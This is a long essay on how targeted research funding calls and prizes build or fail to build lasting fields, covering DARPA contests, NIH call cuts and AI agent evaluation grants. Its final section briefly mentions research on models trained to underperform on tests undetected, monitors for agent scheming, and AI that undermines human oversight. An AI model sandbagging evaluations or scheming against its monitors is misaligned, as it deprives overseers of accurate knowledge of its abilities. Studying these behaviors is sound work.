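| Kyle Vogt | Joined MIT's 2004 team as a student | Co-founded Cruise, whose robotaxis General Motors stopped funding in 2024 |
| David Hall | Entered his own vehicle | Sold laser scanners to other teams, and later to the industry, through his company Velodyne |

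Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities without a driver, so the industry has outlived DARPA's prize by many years. DARPA held its last driverless car race in 2007. Google funded the crucial next stage, starting its project two years later with people from rival teams whom the races had brought together. DARPA's program managers try to arrange this kind of handover, but nobody had planned this one.

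The table lists people who became prominent and omits the members of the other 180 or so teams that applied in 2005. Research on self-driving cars also began before the races. German engineers had driven computer-controlled cars on highways by the 1990s, and Carnegie Mellon had worked on such vehicles since the 1980s, partly with DARPA's money. Kay notes that the races accounted for a small share of DARPA's spending on the technology. Google might have hired the same professors without the races, though it would have had less reason to believe that the cars could work.

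Researchers in the field already had an annual conference before 2004, and most of the academic competitors were established roboticists. The races gave them vehicles, students with rare experience and some shared evidence about which methods worked. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany later used AnnieWAY, their car that had reached the 2007 final, to record street scenes for KITTI, a set of driving benchmarks they published in 2012 with a colleague in Chicago. Computer-vision researchers, including many without a test car, have used KITTI heavily ever since.

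The industry has also taken people from the field. In 2015, Uber hired about 40 researchers and technicians from a Carnegie Mellon robotics center. A company can pay them more than a university can, but it publishes less of what they learn and doesn't train doctoral students. So DARPA's races did more for the industry than for the research community they were supposed to create.

### The Moon prize that nobody won

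In 2007, Google offered up to $30 million through the X Prize Foundation, most of it for the first privately funded team to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 meters and send back video. About 30 teams entered. The organizers extended the deadline several times and paid five teams a total of $5.25 million in 2015 for reaching technical milestones. In early 2018, they announced that no team would launch before the deadline.

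Three of the teams later sent spacecraft toward the Moon. SpaceIL, an Israeli nonprofit, crashed its lander on the Moon in 2019, and the X Prize Foundation gave it $1 million anyway. The Japanese team, Hakuto, became part of ispace, which listed its shares in Tokyo and crashed two landers, in 2023 and 2025. Astrobotic launched a lander in January 2024 that leaked fuel and never reached the lunar surface. William "Red" Whittaker, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist who had led the university's teams in the DARPA races, founded Astrobotic to compete for the prize. The German team's company became insolvent in 2019, and another leading entrant, Moon Express, had not launched anything by mid-2025.

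These survivors needed a new customer. In 2018, NASA began paying companies to carry its instruments to the Moon, and the next year it gave Astrobotic a contract worth about $80 million, more than twice the total Google purse. The contract paid for work in advance, in stages, like an ordinary government purchase. The first two companies to land for NASA, Intuitive Machines in 2024 and Firefly Aerospace in 2025, had not competed for the prize. It is therefore hard to argue that the prize created the industry, though it gave a few engineers a reason to start companies more than a decade before there was a market.

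Masten Space Systems, a winner of the earlier rocket contest, had a similar history. It spent about $2.5 million to win $1.15 million, according to Kay, and NASA later gave it a lunar contract worth about $76 million. Masten went bankrupt in 2022, but its engineers' experience survived because another company in the industry, Astrobotic, wanted it and bought Masten's assets.

Neither contest produced a research field, and neither sponsor had set out to create one. Lunar scientists relied on government space agencies both before and after the prizes. Most of what the teams learned was engineering, which companies have good reason to keep private.

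### The AI Cyber Challenge

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, contestants built systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Forty-two entrants competed for seven places in the final, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest with authors from several finalist teams. A year before the final, DARPA awarded each finalist $2 million, which gave the teams money to keep working (DARPA, 2024). Three of the seven finalists came from industry, three from universities and one from both.

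In the final, each system ran for about 143 hours on 53 software projects, with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. A system could earn up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking the program. The organizers gave fewer points for late answers and reduced the scores of systems that guessed a lot. They wrote most of the flaws themselves so that a language model could not have seen the answers in training.

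Team Atlanta, led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, won $4 million. Two security companies, Trail of Bits and Theori, won $3 million and $1.5 million respectively. CyberScoop reported that the organizers set aside another $1.4 million for teams that could demonstrate their technology in critical infrastructure, and that the three winners planned to put most of their prize money into further research or to look for ways to sell their systems.

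DARPA planned for the aftermath of this contest more carefully than it had for the car races. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning system, says that finalists had to release their code and could get help with commercialization. But *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 hardly anyone outside the original teams could use that code. All seven teams had built their systems for the contest's cloud servers, which no longer existed, and Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines. Four teams had since released a version or instructions for running their system locally, but nobody could combine one team's method for finding flaws with another's for repairing them.

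Chin and colleagues built a common platform, also called OSS-CRS, to solve this problem, so they had reason to stress how bad it was. They moved Atlantis to the platform and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight open-source projects. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* reports that Team Atlanta is now working with the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation to make the platform a standard.

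The problems with the released code stem partly from how the contest worked. DARPA scored whole systems, so each team had to build everything itself, and the scores don't show which technique earned the points. The workshops that followed DARPA's speech tests had made such comparisons easier. The *SoK* study later made some of these comparisons. In it, members of competing teams and people who had helped run the contest jointly examined all seven systems.

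Some competitors in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge were already in the field before it started. DARPA had held a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016, using simplified programs and no language models. ForAllSecure, the Carnegie Mellon spin-off that won it, went on to sell security testing. Shellphish, a group of university hackers, reached the finals of both contests, nearly a decade apart. Its members could keep working on computer security between the contests because the subject had doctoral programs, conferences and grants.

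It is too early to tell whether the 2025 finalists will stay. Research papers are still appearing, including *PatchIsland* (2026), on coordinating AI agents that repair software. Some of the researchers have links to industry, and *SoK* lists Microsoft as an affiliation for three of them, including Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta. The AI companies that supplied the contest's language models are also working on the problem. In November 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and patching vulnerabilities (Johnson, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, 2026). The finalists' systems may soon be out of date, though their experience in testing whether a patch really works should remain useful. The companies' interest also makes it hard to credit the contest with growth in the topic, which better language models would have brought about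 anyway.

### Prizes for past work

The Hamilton Project's *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (2023) defines recognition prizes, such as the Nobel Prize, as rewards for what a researcher has already done. These prizes don't call for work on any particular topic, but the topics they honor grow unusually fast. The study that measured this growth followed newcomers and established researchers for ten years, longer than most of the studies of targeted grants.

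In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) linked 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics. They counted a topic as prizewinning if the laureate had published at least ten papers on it, including some before the award. Ten years after a topic's first prize, it had 40% more papers, 37% more new entrants and 55% more established researchers than similar topics without a prize. Nearly half of the new entrants were publishing for the first time.

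A prize could help a field grow by convincing young scientists that it offers a good career. It could also slow growth by suggesting that the best work is over. The growth that Jin and colleagues found makes a slowdown unlikely as a general rule, but it doesn't prove that prizes cause growth. Committees tend to honor subjects that are doing well, so the prizes may have gone to topics that were already growing.

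Jin and colleagues addressed this by matching each prizewinning topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at a statistically indistinguishable rate in each of the ten years before the prize. They matched on six measures, including papers, citations, newcomers and the number of highly cited scientists. This removes the earlier momentum visible in those measures.

Matching topics on past growth can't remove momentum that only experts could see. Suppose a laboratory publishes a breakthrough and wins a prize a few months later, before other scientists have had time to follow it up. The topic's past growth would look ordinary, but it would then grow unusually fast with or without the prize. Two findings fit this explanation. The extra growth began in the year after the award, which is very soon for people who changed topic because of it to have done the work and published. It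 was also larger when the prize honored recent research, where a committee's inside knowledge would matter most. But a prize for recent work might also be more persuasive to newcomers, so these findings don't settle whether prizes cause the growth. Jin and colleagues describe their results as statistical associations, not causal effects.

For the 2,853 topics with NIH funding records, funding stayed flat after the prize, but the topics still outgrew their matches. At least in biomedicine, then, the newcomers were not following an increase in NIH money. Prize money also made little difference. Topics whose prizes came with cash gained only slightly more citations than topics whose prizes did not. Similarly, medals did at least as well as cash at the English farm shows.

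Comparing the winning topics with those that narrowly lost would also help. Most committees keep their shortlists secret, but the Nobel archives open after 50 years, and the opened records now cover the first few years of the period that Jin and colleagues studied.

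## What happens to a field when targeted money stops

Topics honored by a scientific prize kept attracting newcomers even when their NIH funding stayed flat. A field built by a targeted solicitation also has to keep attracting newcomers if it is to last, because some of its researchers leave each year and the funder stops paying for their replacements when the call ends.

### A simple model of field size

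Suppose a field's size depends only on how many people leave, how many arrive on their own and how many the call brings in. Then

$$N_{t+1}=N_t\,(1-\ell+r)+c$$

where *N* is the number of researchers in year *t*, *ℓ* is the share who leave each year, *r* is the self-sustained recruitment rate and *c* is the number of people the call brings in. The recruitment rate counts newcomers who enter without the call's money, so a rate of 5% means one such newcomer a year for every 20 researchers already there.

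In this illustration, a field starts with 50 people and loses 15% of its researchers each year, while a call adds 60 people a year for five years. These numbers are not estimates for any real field.

| Self-sustained recruitment | Researchers when the call ends | Ten years later | After the same 15 years with no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 275 | 96 | 10 |
| 10% | 310 | 186 | 23 |
| 15% | 350 | 350 | 50 |
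| 20% | 395 | 644 | 104 |

At 5%, the field grows more than fivefold during the call, then shrinks by 10% a year. At 15%, newcomers replace the people who leave, and the field stays at 350. A funder who counted researchers in the call's last year would probably consider both a success.

A larger call delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. If the funder brought in 120 people a year instead of 60, the 5% field would reach about 521 researchers and then shrink at the same rate, falling to 96 about six years later than with the smaller call. To keep 275 researchers in that field, the funder would have to bring in about 28 new people every year indefinitely.

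Whether a field lasts therefore depends on its recruitment rate minus its leaving rate once the call is over. In the model, cutting the leaving rate from 15% to 5% has the same effect as raising recruitment from 5% to 15%. A call can still be worthwhile if the field shrinks afterward, since even at 5% recruitment the field has 96 people after 15 years instead of 10.

The model assumes constant rates, but real rates change. Many grant holders drift back to their old topics when the money ends, so the leaving rate may jump in the year after a call. A field's size may also affect its recruitment. Three hundred people can support a conference and fill a review panel, which makes the field easier to join, but they also compete for the same few jobs and grants. If size helps recruitment more than it hurts, a big call might push a field above the size it needs to sustain itself, and the model would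 understate the value of spending more. A call can also raise recruitment directly by paying for training.

### Wartime medical research

During the Second World War, the US government ran a targeted medical research program through the Committee on Medical Research, which helped to deliver mass-produced penicillin. The committee took its priorities from the military, invited proposals from universities, companies and hospitals, and had expert panels grade them. This was close to a targeted solicitation, although the committee also managed projects actively and ended some of them as its priorities changed. Its contracts cost about $400 million in 2024 dollars, and the government disbanded it in 1945.

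Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, followed the committee's subjects until 1970. They collected records of all 590 contracts and a database of 5.5 million scientific and medical papers published from 1930 onward. They used software to assign subject headings from the National Library of Medicine's dictionary to both. They then compared the number of papers published each year on subjects with at least one contract and on subjects with none, adjusting for lasting differences between subjects and for growth that affected all of them.

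The results depended on how developed a subject was before the war. Gross and Sampat split the subjects at the median number of papers in the 1930s. Those below the median had grown little before 1940. With wartime contracts, they grew quickly relative to subjects without contracts, and for decades afterward they produced 50% to 100% more papers a year than before the war. *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, puts the gain at nearly 100% in the early 1950s and about 60% by 1970. Subjects above the median also grew during the war, but their gain peaked at around 40% in 1946, and by 1970 they had returned to about their 1940 level.

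Individual fields differed widely from these averages. Annual papers on penicillin rose from zero before the war to 450 at the wartime peak, then settled at roughly 150. Research on antimalarial drugs also surged during the war but did not stay high, possibly because the program had largely solved the military's problem. It established that an existing drug could protect troops, and chloroquine, which it had also studied, became a major treatment soon after the war.

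There are several other explanations for the lasting growth:

- *The committee may have picked subjects that were about to grow.* The newer subjects showed little growth before 1940, and military needs differed from civilian ones, so this is unlikely to explain most of the result. Subjects related to drugs, however, were already growing before the war.
- *The war itself may have drawn scientists to military problems.* Gross and Sampat checked this by looking at medical problems from the First World War, when the government had no such program, and found little sign of similar growth. But American medical research was much smaller then, so it had less capacity to respond.
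- *NIH may have paid for the later work.* Gross and Sampat allowed for whether NIH funded a subject between 1948 and 1970, and the results did not change. That check, as they describe it, does not distinguish a subject with one NIH grant from a subject with hundreds.

When the wartime committee's money stopped, the Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, immediately took over its 40 or so open contracts. These became the start of NIH's program of grants to outside researchers, and a wartime panel on penicillin became NIH's first standing review panel. NIH's budget has since grown about a thousandfold after inflation. The wartime results therefore show that a field can outlive the program that started it, but they are weaker evidence that a field can survive without government money.

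The study also counts papers rather than researchers, so the postwar authors may have been different people from the wartime ones. That would be a good sign for a lasting field, since it would mean new people were entering. However, the subject headings date from 2021–22, and a wartime subject that soon faded may never have received its own heading. That would make the funded subjects look somewhat more durable than they were, though it affects the unfunded subjects too.

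Gross and Sampat attribute the lasting effect to things the program left behind that people could keep using, such as drugs, laboratory techniques and manufacturing skills. Before the war, Pfizer made chemicals, chiefly citric acid, which it produced by fermentation. The wartime program needed that skill to make penicillin from mold. Pfizer became the Army's biggest penicillin supplier, then used what it had learned to develop other antibiotics. Similarly, methods for separating blood into its components let later researchers study each one.

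These leftovers raised the self-sustained recruitment rate by giving people without wartime contracts a reason to enter the subject. Companies had products to sell and hired scientists to develop more of them. In the 1950s, drug categories in which the committee had been active produced one or two more new drugs a year than other categories did. The subjects also reached students through a leading medical textbook. Its coverage of them took several years to catch up, but by the early 1950s it had grown 20% to 30% more than coverage of other subjects.

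### Coronavirus research between outbreaks

The 2002 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a disease caused by a coronavirus, drew a rush of researchers, most of whom did not stay. *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections* (Kagan, Moran-Gilad and Fire, 2020) searched the titles of papers for the names of nine diseases and calculated each disease's share of all papers in medicine and biology by year. The share for SARS rose steeply after the outbreak, peaked at twice Ebola's highest share, and fell sharply after 2005. Research on HIV/AIDS continued at a high and steady pace throughout.

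The number of papers also fell, so growth in the total number of medical papers doesn't fully explain the falling share. *Could pre-Covid-19 research into coronaviruses have been otherwise?*, a post on the research policy blog Leiden Madtrics, counted papers on all coronaviruses and found that the number rose and fell after SARS and again after Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a related disease that appeared in 2012. The number was falling again in 2019, just before COVID-19. Klingelhöfer, Braun and colleagues also describe the decline after the two outbreaks as "untypical."

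The SARS outbreak brought in new people. Half of the researchers who published on SARS had published their first paper no more than about four years earlier, the shortest record for any of the nine diseases, compared with eight years for hepatitis C. But those who wrote more than one paper on SARS averaged only 3.8, compared with 6.3 for HIV/AIDS. According to Leiden Madtrics, most researchers who started out on coronaviruses left the subject after four to seven years, probably at the end of a doctorate or a first research job. A few senior researchers remained, but less than a tenth of their papers were on coronaviruses, and there were hardly any mid-career researchers.

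If the typical stay was four to seven years, roughly 14% to 25% of these researchers left each year, so the 15% in the illustration is at the low end. Leiden Madtrics calls its findings preliminary and did not compare coronavirus careers with careers in other fields. In every field, many young scientists leave after a doctorate, so the lack of replacements sets this case apart more than the departures do.

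Leiden Madtrics suggests one reason careers were hard to build. A larger share of coronavirus papers than of cardiology papers acknowledged a specific grant. This might mean that coronavirus researchers depended on temporary outside money, while cardiologists also had steady support from their hospitals and universities, which papers rarely mention. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the history of the materials laboratories, where steady money for a group of universities seems to have helped a field form.

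It is hard to tell how much of the decline came from the loss of funding. Health authorities had contained SARS by 2004, so scientific interest, public concern and funding all fell at about the same time. Kagan and colleagues cite evidence that funding for SARS and MERS research peaked after the outbreaks, and think a lack of money may have contributed to the decline.

Penicillin still had a market after the war because civilians continued to get infections and drug companies could sell them antibiotics. After SARS ended, there were no patients left to study and no customers for a treatment. Researchers who wanted to continue had to persuade a funder to pay for protection against a disease that might never return. The World Health Organization put SARS and MERS on its list of research priorities in 2017 and 2018, but their share of research did not grow, so the listing was evidently no substitute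 for funded positions.

A field can still be very valuable after it shrinks. In the years before COVID-19, researchers working on MERS found how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system, and the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines used the same method. A funder might reasonably pay to keep a small group working on a dormant threat, even though the group would fail the test of having other sources of support.

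### When a grant is late

Labs can lose people during even a short break in funding, including when the money eventually comes back. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied only labs whose R01, NIH's standard research grant, was renewed between 2005 and 2018. Because of late federal budgets and slow reviews, about one in five of these renewals followed a funding gap of more than 30 days. Half of those gaps lasted longer than 88 days.

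Tham and colleagues used university payroll records to identify everyone paid from a laboratory's grants, then linked those people to tax and census data. The sample had about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with a single R01, and about 13,500 in 1,200 laboratories with more than one. They compared how careers changed after a funding gap with how careers changed over the same period in laboratories whose money arrived on time.

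| Group | Effect of a gap of more than 30 days |
|---|---|
| Everyone in single-grant laboratories | 3 percentage points more likely not to be working in the US, a 40% increase |
| Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in those laboratories | 6.1 points more likely, a 60% increase |
| Professors in those laboratories | No effect found |
| Everyone in laboratories with several grants | No effect |

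The effect lasted for at least five years. When a gap pushed people out of US employment, about half seem to have left the country for good, and the group as a whole was 90% less likely to publish in a given year. People who kept working in the US earned 20% less than their counterparts in laboratories without a gap. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, so universities apparently could not cover even a month or two of missing funding.

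The comparison is fairly convincing because the two groups of laboratories had similar staff and funding beforehand, and the effect appears only where one would expect it, among people without permanent jobs in laboratories with no other R01. Some delays might have occurred because weaker proposals needed resubmission, but adjusting for the number of resubmissions did not change the main results.

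The results suggest that when a new field loses funding, it loses students before professors. A count of grant holders a year after a gap would show no change, even though the people who would have replaced them had left. In laboratories with several grants, a second grant protected people almost completely, which also supports using more than one funder as a test of a lasting field.

Losing 3 people in 100 to a funding gap is small compared with the 15% who leave each year in the illustration, so one late payment would not destroy a field. But Tham and colleagues studied only grants that NIH renewed, and when a call ends for good, the money does not resume. They also did not track topics, so their data count a student who moved to another laboratory and another subject as a success, even though the field lost that student.

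The 2025 cancellations may have fallen harder on newcomers. *Effect of the 2025 National Institutes of Health grants disruption* compares 4,961 grants that NIH terminated or otherwise disrupted with about 76,000 that it did not. Researchers with no earlier NIH grant had a 77% higher risk of disruption than others with similar projects, but the difference fell to 22%, and could be zero, when the analysis compared all projects as of the 2024 fiscal year. Researchers holding their first grant of a particular type had a 57% higher risk, which fell to 48% in the second analysis.

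### NIH's cut in targeted calls

NIH is now testing what happens when a funder withdraws targeted calls from many fields at once. Lorsch, the agency's deputy director for outside research, wrote in *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape* (March 2026) that NIH had more than 800 active funding opportunities at the start of 2025 and fewer than 500 at the end. Elizabeth Ginexi, the former program officer, found a much larger drop in newly posted opportunities. In *The NOFO Graveyard* (2026), she counted 120 in 2025, down 83% from an average of 724 a year in 2023 and 2024.

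Both counts can be right, because Lorsch counted the opportunities open on a particular day, including some posted years earlier, while Ginexi counted those NIH posted during the year. If about 800 were open in January, NIH added 120 and fewer than 500 were left in December, then more than 400 must have closed. NIH opportunities often stay open for up to three years, so the number open falls more slowly than the number of new ones. At 120 new opportunities a year, no more than about 360 would eventually be open at once.

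Both figures include program announcements with no reserved money, and Lorsch's apparently includes parent announcements too, so neither counts only targeted solicitations. Set-aside money could therefore have fallen less than the number of announcements, and neither figure shows how much money was set aside.

### Forecasts that never became calls

NIH now lists each planned opportunity as a "forecast" on Grants.gov, the federal website for grants, before posting it. Ginexi argues that officials are holding most of them back. According to *The NOFO Graveyard*, NIH forecast 271 opportunities in 2025 and posted only 120. By those counts, 151 opportunities (56%) never appeared, fewer than the "nearly seven out of ten" it reports.

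An earlier essay, *I Wrote Research Funding Announcements for NIH for 22 Years* (formernih, 2026), apparently also by Ginexi, gives different totals. It counts 391 opportunities entered in 2025, of which 120 were posted and 271 (69%) were not, which matches "seven out of ten." But it later gives the number stuck from 2025 as 151.

Probably 271 is the number of unposted forecasts, and Ginexi subtracted the 120 posted ones a second time. The essay's figures for early 2026 follow the same pattern. It counts 75 forecasts, 14 of them posted, which leaves 61, but later gives the number blocked as 47, which is 61 minus 14. The 69% is therefore probably right for mid-March as the share of forecasts not posted, though only the original Grants.gov records could confirm it. As a measure of how many calls officials had blocked, the 69% is too high, because some of the forecasts were not yet due.

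*The NIH Forecast Graveyard, Revisited* (formernih, 2026) reports that, as of August 12, 2026, NIH had neither posted nor canceled 289 forecasts, and 186 of them were past their planned posting dates. Officials had formally archived another 55. In May, *Release the Forecasts* (Ginexi, 2026) listed 49 stuck forecasts from programs that Congress had directed or supported, including research on opioid addiction and childhood cancer. By August, 19 of the 56 such forecasts on an expanded list had become calls, and 33 were overdue.

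The August essay also reports an unconfirmed claim from sources inside NIH that the White House budget office had paused all new announcements until NIH adopted a simplified template. In May, NIH (2026) described a pilot of a simpler template and plans to extend it, but that page does not mention a pause.

### The case for fewer calls and the case against

Lorsch argues that researchers had to spend time working out which of hundreds of narrow calls fit their work, and that some calls drew few or no applications. Lorsch also says that broad announcements let scientists propose their best ideas instead of tailoring them to a call, and that narrow calls may disadvantage early-career researchers, who can't easily change direction. Myers's data give this last point some support, since new investigators submitted a smaller share of RFA applications than of open ones. Institutes can still issue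 targeted calls when they see a strong need, and can list subjects as highlighted topics. NIH had posted more than 30 highlighted topics by March.

Ginexi replies that targeted calls exist because some problems attract few applications on their own. For example, Ginexi spent years persuading 11 NIH institutes to support a data science training program for doctoral students in the behavioral and social sciences. NIH issued the call in 2019, and the program has since trained more than 100 scholars. Ginexi thinks no professor would have proposed a national program like that through the open competition.

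Ginexi also objects to the new approval process. Institutes and their scientific advisers used to approve targeted calls, but these now also need approval from the NIH director's office, the health department and the White House budget office. Ginexi understood that NIH's leaders wanted to halve the number of calls, but it fell much further. Lorsch's argument explains why NIH would issue fewer calls, but not why it would announce hundreds and then miss its own dates for them. These delays make it hard to tell whether NIH is deliberately relying on open calls or has an unintended backlog.

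The two also disagree about whether fewer calls mean fewer grants. Lorsch says they don't. Ginexi points out that NIH's R01-type awards fell by almost a quarter, from 7,720 in fiscal year 2024 to 5,885 in 2025, but concedes that the fall in calls did not cause this. The more likely cause is that NIH began paying for several years of a grant up front, which uses money that would otherwise have started new grants. NIH had made more than 2,000 such awards by the end of fiscal year 2025, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026).

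AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (October 2026) reports that NIH spent its full budget in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, but the number of awards fell in both. NIH (2026) attributes a dip in awards in October and November 2025 to the government shutdown. With so many causes at work, it is hard to tell from total awards what effect withdrawing calls had.

### Data that could settle it

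To allow comparison between topics, NIH could publish the number of applications, the number of first-time applicants and the money awarded each year for each topic that had a targeted call, counting awards from every kind of call. Spreading each up-front payment over the years it covers would keep the new payment method from distorting the totals. If researchers on formerly targeted topics now apply to the open competition and win about as much money as before, then Lorsch is right that the calls were largely unnecessary. If applications on those topics fall much more than on similar topics that never had a call, Ginexi is right.

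The choice of comparison topics matters because officials may have held back announcements on subjects they disliked and also canceled grants on those subjects. A study could then wrongly attribute the effects of the cancellations to the loss of the announcement. One way around this is to use expiration dates, which NIH set when it issued each announcement, often before 2025. For example, the implementation research announcement is still open, while others happened to expire in 2025 and were not replaced. Comparing topics that lost their announcement early with similar topics that kept theirs would come closer to isolating the effect of the announcement itself.

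Both sides could be right about different topics. Implementation research has trained people and reviewers who know the subject, and it may keep winning grants in open competition, while a rare disease with a dozen researchers and no review panel that understands it may not. An average over all topics would hide that difference, so the analysis should separate topics by how many researchers they had before the call ended, much as Gross and Sampat did with wartime subjects.

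Applications would change within a year or two, since researchers write them soon after a call closes. A change in papers would take longer to appear, because grants that NIH awarded before 2025 will keep producing them for several years. Effects on students would take the longest to appear. Tham and colleagues could trace students only by linking university payrolls to tax records, and someone would need to do the same for the laboratories whose calls expired in 2025.

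## Calls for research on AI agent evaluation since 2023

An agent evaluation measures what an AI agent can do, or how it behaves, by giving it a goal to pursue on a computer and checking the result. In one task from the benchmark TheAgentCompany, for example, the agent has to download a database program's code, build it and start it as a server, and a script checks each step.

Since 2023, philanthropic funders, AI companies and governments have issued funding calls for research on AI agent evaluation. Most of the grants last two years or less, and many of the winners were already building agents or benchmarks when they applied.

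### Open Philanthropy's benchmark call

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid out $25 million through a call for agent benchmarks. Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, announced it in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023). At the time, some experts expected agents built on language models to outperform human professionals at nearly everything within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks could not settle the dispute. Most tested whether a chatbot could answer self-contained questions. The few that tested agents mostly used games or small web tasks, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an agent could do a job.

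The grants ranged from $0.3 million to $3 million, lasted six months to two years, and covered the cost of running the models. Academics, nonprofits, independent researchers and projects inside companies could all apply. The call had no set deadline and closed in July 2024. A companion call for other evidence, such as surveys and randomized trials of AI tools, paid out another $2 million to $3 million.

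Open Philanthropy's call funded tests of what agents can do. Each project had to deliver a set of tasks and at least one agent's results on them. Open Philanthropy excluded proposals mainly meant to design better agents, as well as tests of an AI system's values or of whether it refuses harmful requests.

Three criteria mattered most in choosing among proposals:

- *Construct validity.* A test has construct validity when its score reflects the thing it is meant to measure, which here was the effect that agents would soon have on the real world. A chess score does badly on this criterion because nobody knows what a given rating implies about office work. Open Philanthropy preferred tasks that come up in real professions.
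- *Consequential tasks.* The hardest tasks should matter a great deal if an agent can do them. They should take an expert in a common, well-paid profession at least a few hours. As an extreme example, the call cited a proposal by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman to ask a system to make a million dollars.
- *A continuous scale.* Scores should rise gradually as agents improve, so that the benchmark gives some warning. Several earlier benchmarks had jumped from below 10% to above 50% in a short time. Open Philanthropy admitted that it was unsure how to prevent this, but suggested partial credit and a range of tasks from easy to very hard.

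Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, show how partial credit works in practice. They divide each task into checkpoints worth a certain number of points and score it as

$$S=0.5\times\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}}+0.5\times F$$

where *F* is 1 if the agent completed the whole task and 0 if it did not. An agent that earns three of four points scores 37.5%, and the last point takes it to 100%. The score for a single task therefore still jumps at the end, and only the average over many tasks rises smoothly.

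To get these three properties, Open Philanthropy was willing to accept benchmarks that were expensive to run, needed human graders, gave different results on different runs, or contained only ten or twenty tasks. DARPA made nearly the opposite choice in its speech tests, which used a cheap, repeatable score that any team could calculate. A slow, costly benchmark may be a better guide to what agents will do in real workplaces, but fewer laboratories can afford to use it. Xu and colleagues made little use of the flexibility Open Philanthropy offered. They wrote 175 tasks, graded most of them with scripts, and built the whole environment from free software that anyone can install.

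### The 2025 call and the science of evaluations

Open Philanthropy issued a second call in February 2025, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million. Anyone could apply until April 1, according to Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*. By then, AI companies had promised to take certain precautions if their systems reached dangerous levels of ability, and keeping those promises depends on measuring the abilities correctly. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, the text of the call, argues that evaluation was not mature enough to support these promises. The call covered harder benchmarks, the science of evaluations, and ways for outside evaluators to test companies' models securely.

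The standard for benchmarks rose sharply, mainly because AI had improved. In 2023, a good hard task took a typical expert a few hours. In 2025, it challenged world-class experts and took them days or more, and it had to be relevant to a global catastrophic risk, such as cyberattacks or AI systems that undermine human oversight. Some existing benchmarks were close to saturation, where the best models score too highly for the test to distinguish them. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks that the first call had helped to fund, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat human experts in two of five categories. Construct validity was still required, but a continuous scale was now only desirable.

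The science of evaluations covers questions that no single benchmark can answer. One is how much a model's score can rise after its initial training, through further training, better prompts or better tools. The call cites a study in which further training raised GPT-4's score by 26 percentage points, so an early test could badly underestimate what a later version of the same model can do. Other questions are whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones, and whether a developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test without anyone noticing.

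These topics attracted fewer good proposals than benchmarks did. A week before the deadline, a member of the funder's staff wrote in *Evals projects I'd like to see* that many strong benchmark proposals had arrived but plenty of easy opportunities remained in the other two areas. Applicants may have proposed what they already knew how to build. NIH's genomics ethics program had a similar problem when its calls attracted few philosophers or economists. The page for the 2025 call lists neither the winners nor the total awarded, so its results are harder to judge than those of the first call.

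### Calls from AI companies and governments

The AI Safety Fund has more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners. The fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation*, published in December 2024, offered up to $500,000 for projects of a year or less. Academic laboratories, nonprofits, independent researchers and "mission-driven" companies could apply. The call was broader than its title suggests, asking for ways to detect unexpected behavior in agents, keep humans in control of them, verify an agent's identity, and label AI-generated images and text. Reviewers judged proposals on eight criteria, including feasibility, the team's record and a plan for getting feedback from other researchers.

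The fund was still choosing winners in June 2025 when the Meridian Institute, the nonprofit that ran it, announced its own closure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four AI companies, took over the fund. Applicants had submitted their proposals by January 31, 2025. According to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*, it announced the winners on December 11. If applicants heard no earlier than the public did, they waited more than ten months for a grant that could last at most twelve, and a new language model can be released and become outdated in that time.

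The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees, who shared more than $5 million. They were chosen from over 100 proposals to several calls, including ones on biosecurity and cybersecurity, so only some were funded through the agent call. At least four projects clearly concern agents. The University of Illinois is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Apollo Research is building monitors that detect scheming by agents, and the University of Toronto is studying how agents punish one another for breaking rules.

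The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, announced a grants program at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that the institute received more than 300 applications and chose 20 projects, each with up to £200,000 for about a year of work. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82 before an expert panel assessed them. The program aimed to protect society from the effects of AI, so most projects are about subjects such as disinformation or workplace safety. Several study agents, including an Oxford project on evaluating agents that operate a computer and a King's College London project on how well groups of agents cooperate.

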